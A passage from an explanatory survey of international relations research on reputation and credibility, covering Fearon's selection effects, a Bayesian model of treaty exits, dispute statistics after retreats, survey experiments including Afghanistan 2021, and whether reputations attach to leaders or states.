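There is a further problem with studying only crises. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, models a crisis as a sequence of four decisions:

1. A challenger decides whether to make a threat.
2. The defender decides whether to resist, for example by mobilising its army.
3. The challenger decides whether to carry out its threat.
4. If it does, the defender decides whether to fight.

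Neither side knows how willing the other is to go to war. The challenger can base its first decision only on what it already believes about the defender. If the defender then mobilises, the challenger learns something new. A leader who mobilises and then backs down will suffer for it at home, so a government that does not mean to fight is less likely to mobilise.

Most challengers who expect the defender to fight will leave it alone. The few who challenge it anyway want the prize badly enough to risk war, so they are unlikely to back down when the defender resists. Fearon therefore predicts that when evidence of a defender's strong interest is available beforehand, there will be fewer crises, but deterrence will fail more often in those that do occur. This is a selection effect, because whatever determines which cases a scholar can observe also affects how those cases turn out.

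Suppose a state has 100 potential challengers, 10 of them determined and 90 opportunists. If the state has a record of standing firm, only the determined ones challenge it, and none of them backs down. If it has a record of giving way, all 100 challenge it, and the 90 opportunists withdraw when it unexpectedly mobilises. A scholar who studied only the crises that occurred would find that deterrence never worked when the state had a firm record and worked 90 percent of the time when it had a weak one, because the 90 challenges that the firm record prevented would not be counted.

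Fearon found some evidence of this pattern in 58 crises since 1885, collected by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, in which one state threatened to use force to protect another. The protector's threats were less likely to work if it was allied with the state it was protecting, although an alliance is normally a sign that the protector cares. Trade between the two did not fit his prediction, since it was associated with both a willingness to fight and successful deterrence.

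The same reasoning helps explain why other scholars reached different conclusions about these crises. Fearon (2002) recounts in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that Huth and Russett counted 34 successes among the 58, while Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 as genuine tests of deterrence and at most two of those as successes. Lebow and Stein had excluded many cases in which the threats were not very credible. Fearon argues that excluding them should raise the failure rate among the remaining cases, because the most credible defenders face the most determined challengers.

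Press's cases have the same limitation. Khrushchev chose to issue the Berlin ultimatums and to put missiles in Cuba, so the papers from these crises will not include the occasions on which he considered American behaviour and decided against a challenge.

Fearon's work also gives those who think reputation matters a reason for caution. Huth had found that deterrence was less likely to succeed if the defender had either given in to the same challenger or bullied it in their last crisis. But Fearon noticed that Huth had compared these cases with ones in which the two states had no earlier crisis. When Fearon compared the different kinds of past behaviour with one another, he found differences that would arise by chance about one time in three.

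The clearer result was that deterrence failed in only 2 of the 18 cases without an earlier crisis, and far more often in the 40 cases with one. Fearon argues that this is because a past crisis shows that both states care enough about some issue to risk war over it, whichever of them backed down. The defender's conduct in that crisis might also matter, but these data cannot show that it does.

### How much of Press's case survives

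These arguments don't affect Press's description of what officials said. If Western officials rarely cited Soviet retreats when they predicted Soviet behaviour, that still shows how governments discuss an adversary in a crisis. Press qualifies his claim about credibility with the phrase "at least during crises" in a remark to The Atlantic that Dartmouth reproduces.

Press's inference from that description is weaker. He concedes that a record used to assess interests would count as reputation, so to rule out reputation he would need to show that officials formed their beliefs about Soviet interests without relying on past Soviet behaviour. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that he mostly examined the reasons officials gave in crises, and paid much less attention to whether past behaviour had shaped their beliefs about interests.

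Berlin is still hard for Press's critics to explain. If officials had already taken Khrushchev's lapsed 1959 ultimatum into account, they should have entered the 1961 crisis expecting him to risk less for the city. Yet Press found that Soviet credibility grew over these years. His critics can reply that growing Soviet power outweighed the bad record, and that Soviet threats would have been even more credible if Khrushchev had carried out the first one. That is possible, but it implies that the record had a smaller effect than the change in power, so the case still counts against the strong form of past actions theory.

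Press's account of power also holds up better than his account of interests, because governments can observe an adversary's forces fairly directly and have less need to infer its strength from old disputes. His evidence that German leaders followed the military balance is consistent with this.

In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press observed that leaders who ignored an enemy's past actions assumed that the enemy would study theirs. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the critics of reputation have no good explanation for this. If leaders do use a rival's record, but only to judge its interests, they may be right that the rival studies their record and not notice that they do the same. *The Politics of “Credibility”* suggests instead that leaders may assume an opposing government is inherently more aggressive and irrational than their own. They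 would then have little reason to be reassured by its retreats.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's reply is hard to test against crisis documents because almost any set of them would fit it. A mention of the record can be taken as evidence that it mattered, and silence as a sign that officials had already absorbed it. The reply needs support from evidence that could have contradicted it. A historian could look for such evidence in assessments written before a crisis, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo look for it in how often states face new challenges after backing down.

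Press's advice not to fight for credibility is therefore less well supported than his findings about crises. A record that discourages challenges has some value even if nobody mentions it once a crisis begins, though that value may be too small to justify a war.

### A model with two types of state

A simple model shows when a record should matter, and it can apply to promises as well as threats. The numbers below are hypothetical.

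Suppose there are two types of state. A "binding" state treats a treaty as an obligation and leaves only for a serious reason, while a "convenience" state stays only as long as the treaty suits it. An observer does not know which type a given state is, and assigns each type a probability of 0.5. Over the life of a treaty, a binding state has a 0.2 chance of leaving and a convenience state has a 0.6 chance.

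The state then leaves the treaty. To see what the observer should conclude, imagine 100 states of each type. Of these, 20 binding states and 60 convenience states would leave. Since 60 of the 80 that leave are convenience states, the probability that this state is one of them rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

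P(convenience, given exit) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Now suppose that the other side had been cheating, so that even a binding state would have left with a chance of 0.5. If the convenience state's chance is still 0.6, the calculation becomes:

P(convenience, given exit) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

The observer has learned very little, because both types of state were about equally likely to leave. An observer learns more from an act when one type is much more likely to commit it than the other. In the first calculation a convenience state is three times as likely to leave as a binding one, but in the second it is only 1.2 times as likely. Cheating might also make a convenience state more likely to leave. If it raised that chance to 0.9, the result would be about 0.64 instead of 0.55, and the exit would be more informative, though still less so than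 an unprovoked one.

Staying in the treaty is evidence too. When nobody has cheated, 80 of the 100 binding states and 40 of the 100 convenience states stay, so the probability that a state that stays is a convenience state falls to about 0.33. With these numbers, leaving damages a state's reputation more than staying improves it, because convenience states often stay too.

### Adding present temptation

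The observer now has to decide whether to believe a new promise from the same state. This depends partly on temptation, which is what the state would gain now by breaking the promise, after subtracting the likely costs. At moderate temptation, suppose that a binding state keeps the promise with a chance of 0.9 and a convenience state with a chance of 0.1. Before the exit, the observer's belief that the state will keep its promise is:

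0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

After an unprovoked exit, the observer gives only a 0.25 probability to the binding type, so belief in the promise falls:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

When temptation is low, both types of state have a 0.9 chance of keeping the promise. A convenience state keeps it because breaking the promise would gain the state almost nothing. When temptation is extreme, both types have only a 0.1 chance of keeping it.

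| Temptation to break the new promise | Binding state keeps it | Convenience state keeps it | Belief in the promise with no exit | Belief after an unprovoked exit | Belief after an exit provoked by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Extreme | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last column uses the 0.55 result, in which cheating did not change the convenience state's chance of leaving.

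The fall in belief that the state will keep its promise equals the fall in the probability that it is the binding type, multiplied by the difference between the two types' chances of keeping the promise. At moderate temptation after an unprovoked exit, belief falls by 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20. If the exit was not diagnostic, the probability of the binding type barely changes. If temptation is very low or very high, both types are equally likely to keep the promise. The record therefore matters when the exit was diagnostic and present temptation is between those extremes.

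Each theory of credibility describes part of this table. Current calculus theory predicts that observers will ignore the record and look only at present incentives. An observer who does this makes no mistake when temptation is low or extreme, but she would be wrong to ignore the record when temptation is moderate. Chinese leaders weighing an American pledge of restraint on AI would therefore need to judge both what past exits revealed and how strong the temptation to break the pledge would be.

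The same reasoning may explain some of Press's results. If Kennedy's advisers thought that almost any Soviet leader would respond to an attack that killed Soviet troops in Cuba, they would have learned little about the danger from Khrushchev's earlier retreats. The record could still have mattered in a less serious dispute, where a cautious Soviet leader and a reckless one would have behaved differently.

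An unprovoked exit also does less damage to a state's credibility if the observer already distrusted the state. If she was 95 percent sure beforehand that it was a convenience state, her estimate of the chance that it would keep a promise under moderate temptation would fall only from 0.14 to about 0.11.

### Limits of the model

The model assumes that a state's type never changes. But governments fall and interests shift, which is why Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect a reputation to fade with time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has changed so much since the exit that the observer has to start again from 0.5. This halves the exit's effect on her beliefs. Her probability that the state is the convenience type is then about 0.63 instead of 0.75, and her belief in the new promise at moderate temptation is 0.40 instead of 0.30.

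The model also assumes that everyone agrees about what happened. Governments often disagree about who cheated first, and the state that left will usually say it was provoked. One observer might therefore put belief in its next promise at 0.46 and another at 0.30, with both reasoning correctly from what they think happened. Observers can also read the same event differently. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that in the Syrian crisis of 2013, one could say the United States showed irresolution by not attacking, or resolve by getting the Assad government to agree to dismantle its chemical weapons programme.

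Finally, the states in the model do not try to influence what observers think of them. A real convenience state might stay in an unwelcome treaty to look like a binding one, which would make staying less informative. A state with a bad record might also keep its next promise to repair the damage. If that raised a convenience state's chance of keeping the promise at moderate temptation from 0.1 to 0.4, observers' belief that a state would keep its promise after an unprovoked exit would be about 0.53 rather than 0.30. There is some evidence of similar behaviour in disputes over resolve. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found that, among long-standing rivals, states that had backed down in a past crisis were more likely to start a later dispute. A rival that expected such a state to retreat again could be badly mistaken.

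## What do statistics and experiments show about backing down?

If rivals conclude from a retreat that a state gives way under pressure, they should challenge it more often in the following years. Researchers can test this prediction by counting disputes, without knowing what any official said or wrote. Other researchers have run experiments in which people read about a state and judge how firmly it will act. The researchers can change one detail of the state's past and see whether the judgement changes.

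### Huth's studies of deterrence

Paul Huth and several co-authors ran the best-known early tests. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, they repeatedly found that a state that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in later dealings with the same adversary. Most of their cases involved great powers protecting other countries, or pairs of long-standing rivals. Past actions theory should do well in such cases, because the same two countries often dispute the same issue again. The findings therefore support the theory's weak form at most.

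Huth found that bullying also makes deterrence less likely to succeed. This is hard to explain with past actions theory, because a state that bullies has shown that it will risk war, which should make its adversary more careful next time. A government that has been bullied may become angrier or better armed. But if a crisis can change an adversary's aims and capabilities, a retreat might also invite new challenges without changing anyone's opinion of the state that retreated.

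Fearon noticed that Huth had grouped cases without an earlier crisis with those in which the defender had handled its last one well, which can make giving way look riskier than it is. Suppose deterrence fails in 2 of 20 cases without an earlier crisis, and in half of all cases with one, whatever the defender did in it. If 10 defenders handled their earlier crisis well, deterrence fails for 5 of them, and the combined group has 7 failures in 30 cases, or 23 percent. Deterrence fails for 50 percent of the defenders that gave way, so giving way seems to double the risk, although in this example it has no effect.

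Joseph Grieco's later study of repeated challenges had mixed results too. States that had not used force in past crises faced more challenges from the same opponent, as past actions theory predicts. But states that had lost past crises faced fewer, possibly because a defeat sometimes settles the quarrel by giving the winner what it wanted.

### Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's test

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked beyond great powers and established rivals. They used a data set of 2,332 militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force and border violations to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. Each pair appears twice, so that a challenge by Argentina to Britain is recorded separately from a challenge by Britain to Argentina. The direction matters because a government that has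 backed down may pick a fight to repair its reputation, and a simple count of each state's disputes would mix those fights with challenges from others.

Many disputes end in ways that could reflect well or badly on a state. One that fights and loses, for example, may look weak or brave. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore gave a state a bad record only if it yielded without using force, and a good one only if it used force and achieved all its aims, as the Soviet Union did when it crushed the Prague Spring in 1968. Either record counted in full the following year, then lost a tenth of its original weight each year, reaching zero after a decade.

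The analysis controlled for the two states' capabilities, political systems and alliances, whether they were neighbours and whether either was a major power. It also controlled for the number of disputes the potential target had been in during the previous ten years. A state that is often in disputes has more chances to yield and also attracts more challenges, even if other states learn nothing from its retreats.

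| Record of the potential target | Compared with | Likelihood of a new challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded last year | No yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| Yielded last year, leaving out the state it yielded to | No yielding in ten years | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year | No yielding over territory in ten years | More than 15 times as high, for territorial challenges |
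| No victory by force in ten years | Victory by force last year | 50 percent higher |

Without controls for past disputes, a state that had just yielded was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge. Adding those controls reduced the difference, because part of it came from states that were in many disputes anyway. The remaining effect also appeared in a separate data set of international crises and in an analysis limited to disputes in which people died. It held, too, when each pair of states was compared with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything lasting about the pair, such as an old enmity.

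In another check, they looked only at potential targets that had been in at least one dispute during the previous decade. This avoids a problem like the one Fearon found in Huth's work, because it no longer compares states that yielded with states that had stayed out of disputes.

They also tried a score that sums up a state's whole record over ten years:

Score = sum of w × (retreats − victories by force) / sum of w × (all disputes)

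Here w is the weight of each year, which is 0.9 for last year, 0.8 for the year before and so on. Suppose a state yielded last year, reached a stalemate two years ago and won by force five years ago. Its score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.18. If last year's dispute had been its only one, the score would be 1, the worst possible. A retreat therefore counts for more when the state has few other disputes on record. This score predicted challenges about as well as the simpler measure.

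### How far the effect spreads

The 60 percent increase among other states suggests that bystanders also learn from a retreat, though less than the state that benefited from it. This goes beyond the weakest version of past actions theory, in which a retreat matters only to the opponent who saw it firsthand.

The issue in dispute made a larger difference. Retreats over other issues raised the risk of territorial challenges much less than retreats over territory did, which supports the weak form of past actions theory over the strong one. The increase after retreats over other issues narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067), so a small effect across issues remains possible. Disputes about who should govern a country followed much the same pattern, but disputes about policy did not. A change of leader after the retreat made no detectable difference.

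The fifteenfold increase is partly a result of which states are being compared. Most states have no serious border dispute in a given year, so their risk of a territorial challenge is tiny. A state that has just yielded over territory has at least one contested border and may have others. Those disputes would probably have caused some of the increase even if nobody had changed their opinion of the state.

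The rise in challenges after a retreat contradicts Mercer's prediction that an adversary will not think a state weak for backing down. The lower risk after a victory fits his view that firmness can give a state a reputation for resolve. But the finding about victories is less secure. It disappears without the control for past disputes, and current calculus theory could explain it equally well, because a state that wins a war has shown its strength as well as its resolve.

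### What a retreat costs

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compare the effect of a recent retreat with that of democracy, since democracies rarely fight one another. Whether a state had backed down in the previous year made slightly more difference to its risk of being challenged than whether the pair of states were both full democracies or included a full autocracy. Many measures of power had larger effects.

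Doubling a small risk still leaves a small risk. Suppose a state has 100 potential challengers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a dispute with it in any year. It should expect one challenge in ten years. Now suppose that it yields to some other state, and that the risk from each of the 100 rises by 60 percent, with the increase shrinking by a tenth of its original size each year. The extra risk over the decade is:

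0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 3.3 years of ordinary risk

Since there are 0.1 challenges in an ordinary year, this comes to 0.33 additional challenges, or about one for every three retreats. Many of the disputes in the data were minor. At that rate, concern for reputation could justify standing firm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but it could hardly justify a war. The number of additional challenges would be larger for a state with many determined enemies.

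Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's advice is consistent with this. They think reputation is most valuable to a country like the United States, which has commitments in several regions and cannot concentrate its forces in all of them at once. But they reject, at least as a guide for later policy, Schelling's judgement that the 30,000 American deaths in Korea were "undoubtedly worth it" for their effect on Soviet expectations. Writing in 2016, they saw no adversary comparable to the Soviet Union and thought a loss on that scale would be far too great.

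### Does the test measure reputation?

In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist who studies American coercion, replied that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had not measured reputation, which is a belief that others hold. The data they used show only how one dispute ended and whether another began. In her view, their conclusion holds only if all states draw the same lesson from a dispute and apply it for years, but the participants often cannot agree on who won.

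She is right that the data do not show what anyone believed. But the conclusion does not require every state to draw the same lesson. If a tenth of potential challengers took a retreat as a sign of weakness and the rest ignored it, challenges would still become more common, though by less than if all of them had seen weakness. She also summarises the result as showing that states good at winning disputes fight less often. That describes the finding about victories, but the main finding concerns states that yielded without fighting.

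Other reasons why challenges follow retreats are harder to rule out. A government facing a revolt at home may yield to one neighbour and then receive demands from others because they can also see the revolt. Those neighbours would be judging its present power, as current calculus theory predicts, but a measure of national capabilities might not capture the revolt. The concession itself may also weaken the state, since handing over a mountain pass, for example, makes it easier to attack.

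Neither explanation fits all the results. A revolt should lead rivals to make demands of every kind, so it does not easily explain why territorial challenges mainly follow territorial retreats. The loss of a pass could explain the territorial pattern, but many retreats involve no such loss. Beliefs about the state's resolve would explain both the pattern across issues and the weaker effect on bystanders. Reputation is therefore a plausible cause, but the statistics cannot completely separate its effect from that of the weakness that may have led the state to yield.

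Pfundstein Chamberlain's own research concerns threats meant to make another state change its behaviour. She found that the United States followed through on all such threats in crises between 1945 and 2007, yet after the Cold War they failed more often than not. A record of carrying out threats was evidently not enough to make the next one succeed. But her evidence cannot show how much the record mattered, because it includes no threats that the United States failed to carry out.

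She explains the failures by distinguishing a state's willingness to start military action from its willingness to suffer losses and inflict violence. In Libya in 2011, for example, the United States was ready to bomb but unwilling to sacrifice much. Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003, but earlier American withdrawals had led him to doubt that it would go far enough to overthrow him. A state can therefore have a good record of starting fights but a bad record of enduring them, and its adversary may consider both.

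### Experiments on how people judge resolve

Experiments can measure the perceptions that are missing from the dispute data. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge descriptions that differ in many respects at once. The participants, who were American citizens, assessed a crisis between two unnamed countries. The researchers varied the countries' capabilities, their stakes, their behaviour in past crises and the signals they had sent. Some signals, such as a public threat, make it embarrassing for a leader to back down later, while others, such as mobilising troops, cost money whatever happens next.

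In real disputes, states that back down are often weaker or care less about the outcome, so historians and statisticians cannot fully separate the effect of a state's record from the effects of its strength and interests. The experiment assigns records at random, so countries with a record of backing down are on average just as strong as the others and have just as much at stake. If participants judge them less resolute, the record must be the reason.

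Participants relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, and Kertzer and colleagues call them "intuitive deterrence theorists". The record mattered even to people who also had information about power and interests. These findings contradict both the claim that observers ignore past behaviour once they know a state's present situation and any version of past actions theory in which the record outweighs everything else. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) report in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* that these effects did not depend on participants' education or views on foreign policy.

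Participants also thought democracies were less resolute than autocracies. This was less expected, because an influential theory holds that democratic leaders make more credible threats since voters punish them for bluffing. Jonathan Renshon and colleagues later found a similar pattern among citizens of the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea. People may therefore find American threats less credible because the United States is a democracy, regardless of its record.

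Kertzer and colleagues also ran a related experiment on a group of elite decision makers and report that they agreed with the public about costly signals and about democracies. This gives some support for generalising from citizens to officials, but it does not establish that officials give past behaviour the same weight as citizens do.

The conjoint method also makes a country's record unusually easy to use, because participants see it on the page beside the country's capabilities and stakes. In a government, somebody has to remember an old crisis, think it relevant and persuade colleagues to agree. The experiment shows that people use a record when it is in front of them, whereas Press wanted to know whether officials would bring it up themselves.

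### Beliefs about what the other side believes

A state's record may also influence a crisis through what each side thinks the other believes. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* examines this in a survey experiment on "quasi-elites", respondents who resemble decision makers more closely than the general public does. Suppose country A learns that country B stood firm in its last crisis. A expects B to stand firm again, so A becomes more willing to compromise. B expects A to reason this way, which gives B more cause to hold out. A anticipates this and becomes even more willing to compromise.

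In the experiment, beliefs about beliefs accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the effect of B's record on respondents' estimates of its resolve.

This gives leaders a reason to care about their own record, even if they think records reveal little about a state's character, as long as they suspect the other side takes records seriously. It may also help explain why the officials in Press's cases worried about their own reputations but rarely discussed the Soviet Union's, though an experiment on survey respondents cannot establish what those officials were thinking.

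### Afghanistan, 2021

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan allowed researchers to study reactions to a real retreat. Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August 2021, during a chaotic evacuation, and many American politicians and retired officers said that allies and rivals would doubt the United States. Good Authority's *Did the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility?* (2023) describes an experiment in which D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko tested this claim in early 2022 with members of the public in the United States, South Korea and China.

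The researchers reminded some respondents of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, then asked about American military support for allies. Americans who were reminded expected foreigners to have slightly less confidence in that support. The reminder had no discernible effect on whether South Koreans and Chinese themselves thought the United States would defend its allies. Some respondents also read that the withdrawal might let the United States move military resources to East Asia. South Koreans and Chinese who read this had more confidence in American promises than those who did not.

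These results fit current calculus theory well. Respondents in East Asia cared about the forces available in their region, and a retreat elsewhere could even reassure them. Good Authority cites a similar finding by Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel about the American exit from Vietnam, which European allies largely welcomed because they expected it to free money and attention for their own defence. The strong form of past actions theory predicts the opposite in both cases. The weak form is consistent with the results, since Afghanistan was not a treaty ally and lay in a different region.

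The experiment found no effect from the reminder, but the withdrawal itself may have had one. By early 2022, most people who followed the news already knew that the United States had left Afghanistan. If the withdrawal had lowered their confidence the previous August, a reminder a few months later need not have lowered it again.

Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, avoided this problem by using surveys that were already under way when Kabul fell on 15 August 2021. They compared the answers that 17,258 people in 24 countries gave in the 30 days before and after that date. After adjusting for differences between countries and respondents and for trends over time, they found that approval of American leadership fell by 4.7 percentage points. It had risen by about 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump that January. Approval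 of Russian and Chinese leadership did not rise as approval of the United States fell.

Respondents said whether they approved of the job American leaders were doing, so the drop in approval does not show that they thought American promises less credible. Someone could be appalled by the scenes at Kabul airport and still expect the United States to defend South Korea. The decision to leave was also already public, so the study captured reactions to how the withdrawal went. The 24 countries did not include China or Russia. The two studies are therefore compatible. The fall of Kabul hurt America's image, but there is little sign that it made people in East Asia doubt American commitments there.

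### From survey respondents to rival leaders

Experiments with unnamed countries help researchers isolate the effect of a record, but real observers already have feelings about the state they are judging. Chubb and colleagues used 2022 surveys of 13,051 people in 11 of China's neighbours, including Japan, India, Vietnam and Taiwan. Respondents imagined a crisis between China and their own country, then estimated how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down. Those who thought China more capable also thought it more resolute. Negative feelings towards China predicted higher estimates of its resolve about as strongly as perceived capability did.

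The surveys cannot show whether disliking a country leads people to expect aggression from it, or the reverse. Either way, two observers who know the same facts can reach different conclusions. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea. Chubb and colleagues recall that some foreign observers took this as proof of resolve, while others concluded that China would not carry out its threats.

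Governments also make these judgements in groups. Chubb and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wayne and co-authors, which found that groups tend to see an adversary as more resolute than individuals do. An average of individual survey answers could therefore understate how resolute a rival looks to a cabinet or a politburo.

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler see scholars moving towards agreement that reputation matters in world politics. They credit recent work with clarifying when it matters most, but think scholars still cannot fully explain how observers draw conclusions from past behaviour. They say researchers have focused on the situation and paid too little attention to the psychology of the person judging it. Chubb and colleagues quote their suggestion that "it would be better to talk about credibility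 and reputation for what". Yarhi-Milo also co-wrote the 2015 statistical study and the conjoint experiment, so the review partly reflects one side of the debate.

The two main kinds of evidence concern different people. The dispute statistics record governments' decisions but provide no direct evidence of what their leaders believed. The experiments measure beliefs, but mostly those of people who will never make such a decision and lose nothing by getting the answer wrong. A leader has intelligence reports, advisers and perhaps years of dealings with the other side. A Chinese leader might therefore know enough about American interests to rely less on the American record than a survey respondent would. But he might instead give the record more weight, because officials in his foreign ministry remember incidents that most respondents have forgotten or never knew about.

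## Does the record belong to the president or to the country?

Suppose one American president leaves a treaty and the next offers a rival a new agreement. If the rival blames the exit on the previous president, the new one starts with a clean record, but if it blames the United States, every later president has to overcome that record. Who gets the blame also affects how hard a government should work to protect its reputation, since voters can get rid of a bad reputation at the next election if it belongs only to the president.

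Robert Jervis asked in 1982 whether a president who acts boldly leads other governments to expect the same of his successors. Most scholars have assumed that the reputation belongs to the country. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, looked at 42 prominent works on reputation and found that 69 percent attached it to the country and 21 percent to the leader.

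Officials have considered both the leader and the country as possible owners of a record. In 1956, when Stalin's successors began to discredit him, American officials wondered whether the successors hoped to gain respectability abroad through "a complete break with the past". An American document from a few years later described Khrushchev as lacking Stalin's arbitrary control. The Americans were asking how much Khrushchev could decide for himself, as well as what he was like.

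### Leaders with more or less control

Renshon and colleagues argue that a reputation attaches mainly to whoever has the most influence over a decision, because observers can forecast more accurately by studying the people who will decide. If a dictator controls foreign policy, his own past is the best guide, but if a party or parliament constrains the leader, the country's past is more useful. The balance can also differ by issue within a country. Democratic leaders usually have more control over national security than over monetary policy, so their personal records should matter more on security.

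In August 2014, the researchers tested this argument on 1,804 Americans recruited through an online labour market. Participants read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries, A and B. The description varied at random. Country A had either stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, under either its present leader or a previous one, and the leader had either "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

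On average, they put the chance that A would stand firm at 35 percent if it had backed down before and 80 percent if it had stood firm. When the leader had complete control, a firm record raised the estimate by 51 percentage points if the present leader had earned it and by 28 points if a predecessor had. More than half of the effect therefore remained after a change of leader. The gap between the two effects was 8 points smaller when the leader had very little control, as the theory predicts.

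A second experiment, in February 2015, used a detailed scenario of a crisis between the United States and Iran. A firm Iranian record raised the estimate from 32 to 66 percent. The record's effect was 11 points larger under the same leader than under a different one if the leader was influential, but only 5 points larger if he was not. The reported effect under a different leader was 38 points. This is hard to reconcile with the overall effect of 34 points, which should lie between the effects for the same leader and a different one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that both kinds of reputation exist than of their exact sizes.

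Participants in both experiments were told how much influence the leader had. A foreign government often has to guess, and Renshon and colleagues expect their theory to hold only where observers can judge a leader's influence fairly well.

### Khrushchev's view of two presidents

Lupton gives the leader a larger role in her book *Reputation for Resolve* (2020). She ran experiments in which participants judged a leader's resolve over several rounds, then judged a new leader of the same country. *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book, reports that the new leader's own conduct strongly influenced these judgments, whatever the predecessor's reputation. Early statements and actions mattered most, and later behaviour did not easily change the first impression. But Lupton also finds, in her final chapter, *Conclusion*, that a state's existing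 reputation influences how observers interpret what its leader says and does.

Her archival chapters compare Khrushchev's views of Eisenhower and Kennedy. Eisenhower quickly gained a reputation for resolve. Kennedy had talked tough in his election campaign, but he wavered in April 1961 during the Bay of Pigs invasion, a failed landing in Cuba by US-armed exiles. Khrushchev concluded that Kennedy lacked resolve, and changed his mind only after Kennedy had responded firmly several times.

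Kennedy had been president for only three months when the Bay of Pigs invasion failed, and Eisenhower's reputation did little to protect him. An observer judging only the United States might also have thought less of it after the failure, but Eisenhower's eight years in office should have softened the effect. The contrast supports Lupton's view that Khrushchev judged the two men separately.

At a summit in Geneva, Khrushchev thought that Eisenhower deferred to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, and paid more attention to Dulles's resolve. This fits Renshon and colleagues' theory, because Khrushchev was studying the man he believed was in charge. Kathleen Powers, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, suggests that Khrushchev may instead have already thought the Americans resolute and looked for someone who confirmed it. For example, he stressed Eisenhower's firmness over Taiwan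 but seemed to ignore his weaker response in Iraq.

Powers also questions what Lupton's experiments show. Participants could choose which information to open. Nearly 87 percent opened the leader's statements in the first round, but only 60 percent looked at his or her behaviour in the second and 45 percent in the third. The later results therefore describe people who cared enough about behaviour to look it up. This is relevant to Press's question of whether officials consult a record without prompting, because most of Lupton's participants did not do so in the third round.

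### What a change of leader does

*Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith 2002) uses a formal model to show how replacing a leader could restore trust. In the model, leaders keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises. If a record of honesty belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to replace one whom rivals have caught bluffing, because rivals will believe her successor. Citizens gain nothing by replacing her if the record belongs to the whole country.

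The threat of removal also makes the leader more honest. If a bluff would gain her 3 and the resulting disbelief would lose her 2 over the rest of her time in office, she would bluff. But if voters would remove her for bluffing, and staying in office is worth 4 to her, she would tell the truth. The model therefore predicts that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home.

If rivals judge each leader separately, a treaty has less protection once the president who made it leaves office. A successor who abandons it has not broken her own word, so rivals have no reason to think her dishonest, and voters have no reason to remove her to restore trust. Personal reputations could therefore make a promise more reliable while its maker is in power, but not afterwards.

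Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, looked for evidence of reputation in military disputes. Leaders who have not yet established a reputation gain most from showing resolve early, when it can still discourage many later challenges. They found that disputes were especially likely to escalate to force soon after a new leader took office, and that this likelihood declined over time if the state could reasonably expect further disputes. Changes in political institutions had a similar effect, which suggests that institutions, as well as leaders, have reputations.

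The early fighting could have another cause. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), a study of ancient China, attributes conflict after a succession to the domestic constraints on new rulers. A ruler who is insecure at home might behave differently towards other states even if nobody abroad had formed an opinion of him.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a change of leader after a retreat made no detectable difference to the risk of new challenges. If the bad reputation had belonged only to the leader who backed down, that risk should have fallen when he left office, so the finding is evidence against a purely personal reputation.

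This result is compatible with the experiments, in which much of the effect of a record survived a change of leader. Disputes are rare, so a statistical study could miss a moderate difference. Rivals may also test new leaders because they know little about them, as earlier research cited by Renshon and colleagues suggests. A rival that did not blame a new leader for her predecessor's retreat might still challenge her to find out whether she would fight, and such tests could hide any benefit of a clean record. On balance, the evidence suggests that a reputation for resolve belongs partly to the leader and partly to the state, though how much belongs to each is uncertain.

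### Reputations formed at home

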